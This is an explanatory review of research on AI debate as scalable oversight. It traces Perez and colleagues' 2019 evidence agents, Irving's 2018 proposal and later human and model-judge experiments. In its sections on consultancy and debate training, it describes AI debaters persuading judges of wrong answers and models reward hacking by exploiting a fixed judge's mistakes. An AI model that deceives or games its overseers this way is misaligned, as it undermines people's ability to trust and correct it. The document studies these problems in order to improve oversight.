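Unlike the human readers, the judge did better with selected sentences than with the full passage. The largest gain was on long RACE passages, where the full text had helped the judge very little and accuracy rose from 44.1% to 50.2% with selected sentences. Random sentences gave 44.7%, so shortening the passage wasn't enough to produce this gain.

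A judge trained on all of RACE still did much better, at 60.0%, partly because it had about ten times as much training data. On short passages, where length isn't a problem, it scored 64.7% and the judge with less data scored 57.4%. If the extra data adds the same 7.3 points on long passages, then length caused a loss of 8.6 points, and the agents' sentences recovered 6.1 of them.

Learning from a trained reading model made no difference on long RACE passages, where the word-matching agent with fastText scored highest, but it mattered more in the other two tests. On DREAM, the search agent with BERT base raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.9%, though one word-matching agent reached 67.3% and beat the learned agent. On high-school questions, the same search agent raised accuracy from 50.7% to 53.0%, while the word-matching agents did about as well as the full passage.

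These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried limits of three to six sentences per agent and reported whichever worked best. They also chose the best number of random sentences, so the comparison with random selection is reasonably fair. The comparison with the full passage is less fair, because the full passage had no setting to adjust.

The round robin may itself help the judge. The judge reads 6 to 12 sentences at a time, but four agents quoting six sentences each can show it up to 24 different ones over the whole contest, which is most of a 30-sentence passage. The final scores also average several readings, which tends to reduce a model's errors. The paper describes the random baseline as a single set of sentences, so some of the agents' lead over it may come from the averaging.

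BERT's 512-token limit may also have hurt the full-passage judge's performance on long RACE passages, though this is an inference because the paper doesn't report how many passages the limit affected. By Berzak and colleagues' averages, 30 sentences would be about 420 words in a middle-school passage and 590 in a high-school one, and BERT also counts punctuation and splits some words into pieces. The judge would have lost the end of many passages, while a search agent can test each sentence separately. But the limit probably isn't the main explanation, because the learned agent also reads the passage through BERT, and its sentences worked about as well as any. The limit also shouldn't affect most of DREAM's long dialogues, since their sentences average only about seven words.

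Sampling error matters most for DREAM. Perez and colleagues don't give the number of questions about long dialogues, but Sun and colleagues' whole test set has only 2,041 questions, and a typical dialogue is less than half the required length. If there were 200 such questions, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of more than 3 points. The high-school test is much larger, with 3,498 questions and a standard error of slightly under 1 point. The 2.3-point gain there is probably real, but the learned agent's 1.2-point gain could easily be due to chance.

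On high-school questions, the judge improved mainly on the types it had answered worst with the full passage. Perez and colleagues suggest that removing distracting sentences helps when a passage has unusual words or complicated sentences. The judge did worse with the selected sentences than with the full passage on easier questions that it could answer by matching words, for which it had learned from full passages. When the judge trained on short passages was tested on other short passages, the agents' sentences made almost no difference. It scored between 56.7% and 57.7% with them and 57.4% with the full text.

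## Was this a step towards debate as oversight, and what have later experiments found?

Perez and colleagues compared evidence extraction to debate, citing *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a form of oversight.

### The 2018 proposal

Developers often train AI systems by having people judge their behaviour, but this stops working when a task is too complicated for people to judge. Irving and colleagues suggested that a second AI system could help by pointing out flaws. In their proposal, two agents each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards an agent only for winning. Both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

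Suppose two agents are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stays short because it follows one line of objections instead of listing everything in favour of either place.

Irving and colleagues' debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a dishonest agent will lose to an honest one, and training should favour honesty. They treat the claim as something to test by experiment.

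They also give a mathematical analogy. Let $H$ be a judge that can only do quick calculations, meaning ones whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question $q$. With one agent, the answer is yes if the agent can find some justification $x$ that the judge accepts. An opponent adds a second condition, that no reply $y$ changes the verdict:

$$\exists x.\, H(q,x) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \exists x\, \forall y.\, H(q,x,y)$$

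The first formula covers the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With enough alternating turns, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists think is much larger.

A lone evidence agent is like the first formula because it looks for a sentence that the judge accepts. That would be enough if the judge accepted only good evidence, but the 2019 agents often found convincing sentences for wrong answers.

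### The pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues tested a version of debate without language. They trained an image classifier, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from four or six of their pixels, chosen at random. Two players then saw the whole image. One supported the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could lie about a pixel, but each could choose pixels that made its own digit look likely.

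The players chose their moves by simulating thousands of continuations and checking the judge's response, much as a search agent tries out sentences.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels (%) | Honest wins, liar can switch digits (%) | Honest wins, liar names one digit first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

When the liar had to name a digit in advance, the honest player did much better because it could look for pixels that didn't fit that digit. The test was demanding, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and the liar won if any succeeded.

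The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. An honest player couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. Quoting has the same limitation, since a quoted sentence can't show what the passage leaves out.

### How close were the evidence agents to debate?

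| | Debate as proposed in 2018 | Pixel experiment | Evidence agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the answers? | The agents | The researchers | The researchers |
| What can agents present? | Any short statement | Pixels | Sentences from the passage |
| Can it be false? | Yes | No | No |
| Can agents respond to each other? | Yes | Only by choosing pixels | Only by choosing sentences, and not in the tests with people |
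| What does the judge see? | The debate, and parts of any large source that the agents reveal | The revealed pixels | The quoted sentences |

The evidence agents are much more like the pixel players than full debaters. In both experiments, the agents choose what to reveal to convince a fixed judge that can't see the source. Irving and colleagues recommended hiding information from the judge as a substitute for using agents cleverer than people, which weren't available for testing.

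This substitute is limited because the 2019 agents, though they had access to the passage, were worse readers than the people judging them. Those people could therefore recognize a weak quotation, but they might not be able to find the flaws in a more capable system's arguments.

The agents also couldn't explain why a rival's quotation was misleading, so the reader had to compare the quotations without help. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether lies are easy to refute, although right answers were easier to support in the experiment.

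A lone evidence agent corresponds to the expert in "consultancy", a setup named in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy because consultancy shows what happens when nobody challenges the expert. Perez and colleagues tested both lone and competing agents, but for lone agents they reported how often people chose the assigned answer, not how often they were right. We therefore can't tell from their results whether people were more accurate with competing agents than with a lone one.

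### Adding arguments to the quotations

Perez later helped lead an experiment that added written arguments. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers read each story and argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

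The judges, 194 Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. The researchers report accuracy separately according to which earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting? | Story only (%) | With quotations (%) | With quotations and arguments (%) |
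|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Quotations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 points. Adding arguments lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Lack of time probably wasn't the main reason the arguments didn't help, since the typical judge who saw them finished in 57 seconds, and longer time limits hadn't helped in a pilot. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey had decided to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them.

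The writers had worked independently, so they hadn't responded to each other's arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments. They gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each decision and let them abstain.

Arguments can point out what is missing from a text. For example, the wrong answer to one question about an alien ship involved bounty hunters, and a writer objected that the story never mentions any. But judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments answered 72.2% of questions correctly and 20.7% incorrectly, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who saw only quotations. When the researchers gave judges more reason to abstain, judges answered 64.7% of questions correctly with arguments and 66.7% with only quotations, and the error rates were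 almost equal. None of these differences was statistically significant.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In both of these experiments, judges could check the story. Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, as Perez and colleagues had hidden their passages, and let the judges question the debaters over several rounds. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. They could quote short excerpts from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

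Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project. When they replaced the experts with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have caught. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant might do this even better. This suggested that greater skill would make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

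Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), again including Perez, tested that prediction with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for different answers over three rounds, and a tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and answers, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. A model judge was right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same three conditions.

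To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most convincing. This is close to what a search agent does with sentences. They then measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share of debates equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

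A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for right and wrong answers. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for right answers, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges were therefore more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, because the consultants improved most at defending wrong answers.

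The consultancy result matches the 2019 finding that stronger evidence agents working alone improved mostly at supporting wrong answers. The debate result has no clear counterpart in the 2019 paper, since the most persuasive agent on DREAM didn't give readers the most useful combined evidence. The difference may be that the later debaters could argue against a misleading quotation in their own words, though they were also far more capable models.

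An appendix to the 2024 paper contains the closest later test of the 2019 design. Khan and colleagues let experts use quotations only, arguments only, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as expert and judge. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. Free-text arguments made wrong answers easier to defend, because experts could invent claims the judge could not check. The researchers still used both quotations and arguments in their main experiments because they considered the combination more natural for human readers.

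The appendix result fits the finding that quotations helped hurried readers but arguments didn't. On reading tests, much of debate's benefit may therefore come from verified quotations, which the 2019 agents already provided. None of these studies repeated the quotations-only test with human judges who couldn't see the story, so it is unclear how much the arguments contributed to the 88%.

### Influence and resemblance

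In the 2019 paper, Perez and colleagues thank Irving, Nikita Nangia and Sam Bowman for helpful conversations. Perez, Nangia and Bowman later worked together on the single-turn study.

There is less evidence that the paper itself shaped that research. Both 2022 papers cite Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, but neither cites the 2019 paper. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman traced his debate research to the 2018 proposal and related work by Irving, Amanda Askell, Beth Barnes and Evan Hubinger. Khan and colleagues cite the 2019 paper as earlier work with language-model debaters, and note that its agents could only extract statements from a text. The 2019 paper was an early experiment with a restricted form of debate, but the later studies took the idea mainly from the 2018 proposal.

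### When the judge has no hidden text to discover

If debaters help mainly by revealing parts of a hidden text, they may help little when the judge can already see all of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that an earlier study by Zachary Kenton and others (2024) found debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy when the judge could see everything.

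Elasky and colleagues studied programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic was assigned an answer to defend. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The judge scored about 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of the five combinations of models, although the gain for one of them fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two.

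In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to take the objections on trust. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement over the critic's first response, so the 2019 paper's lack of rebuttal may matter less than its lack of explicit criticism.

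A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a LessWrong post about the study, worried that F1 might favour debate because judges who give more balanced verdicts score higher on it. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because in the successful combinations judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 points less often with debate and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

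Human judges have also done better with debate on factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on statements about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and had about half the judges start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

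| Study with human judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy (%) | Accuracy before and after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |

(For Khan and colleagues, the first figure is the accuracy of judges who saw only the question and answers.)

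In all three studies, judges were about nine or ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Carro and colleagues' result is the least certain. Their debate group started ten points below their consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only a little above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Judging by the percentages, the group probably had 92 people, so the usual margin of error would be about 10 points either way. When judges answered a related question after the debate, instead of the one debated, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

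In the same study, debates had mixed effects on model judges. Without an induced belief about the topic, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models answered most questions correctly before reading the debates, so they had less room to improve than people did.

Weak judges may do better when the experts cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of models, the cooperative format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger judges.

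### Training models through debate

Most of these studies used debate to help a judge answer questions, but Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training on mathematics problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward, so the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is called reward hacking.

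Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training and had no access to the correct answers.

With ordinary RLAIF, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the judge increasingly accepted wrong solutions. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. The gain of about two points was small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters for tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

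Kenton and colleagues warn that debaters can also learn to exploit the judge, and probably will unless the rules of the debate prevent it. The search agents in the 2019 paper may have exploited the judge's quirks, which would be a simpler version of this problem.
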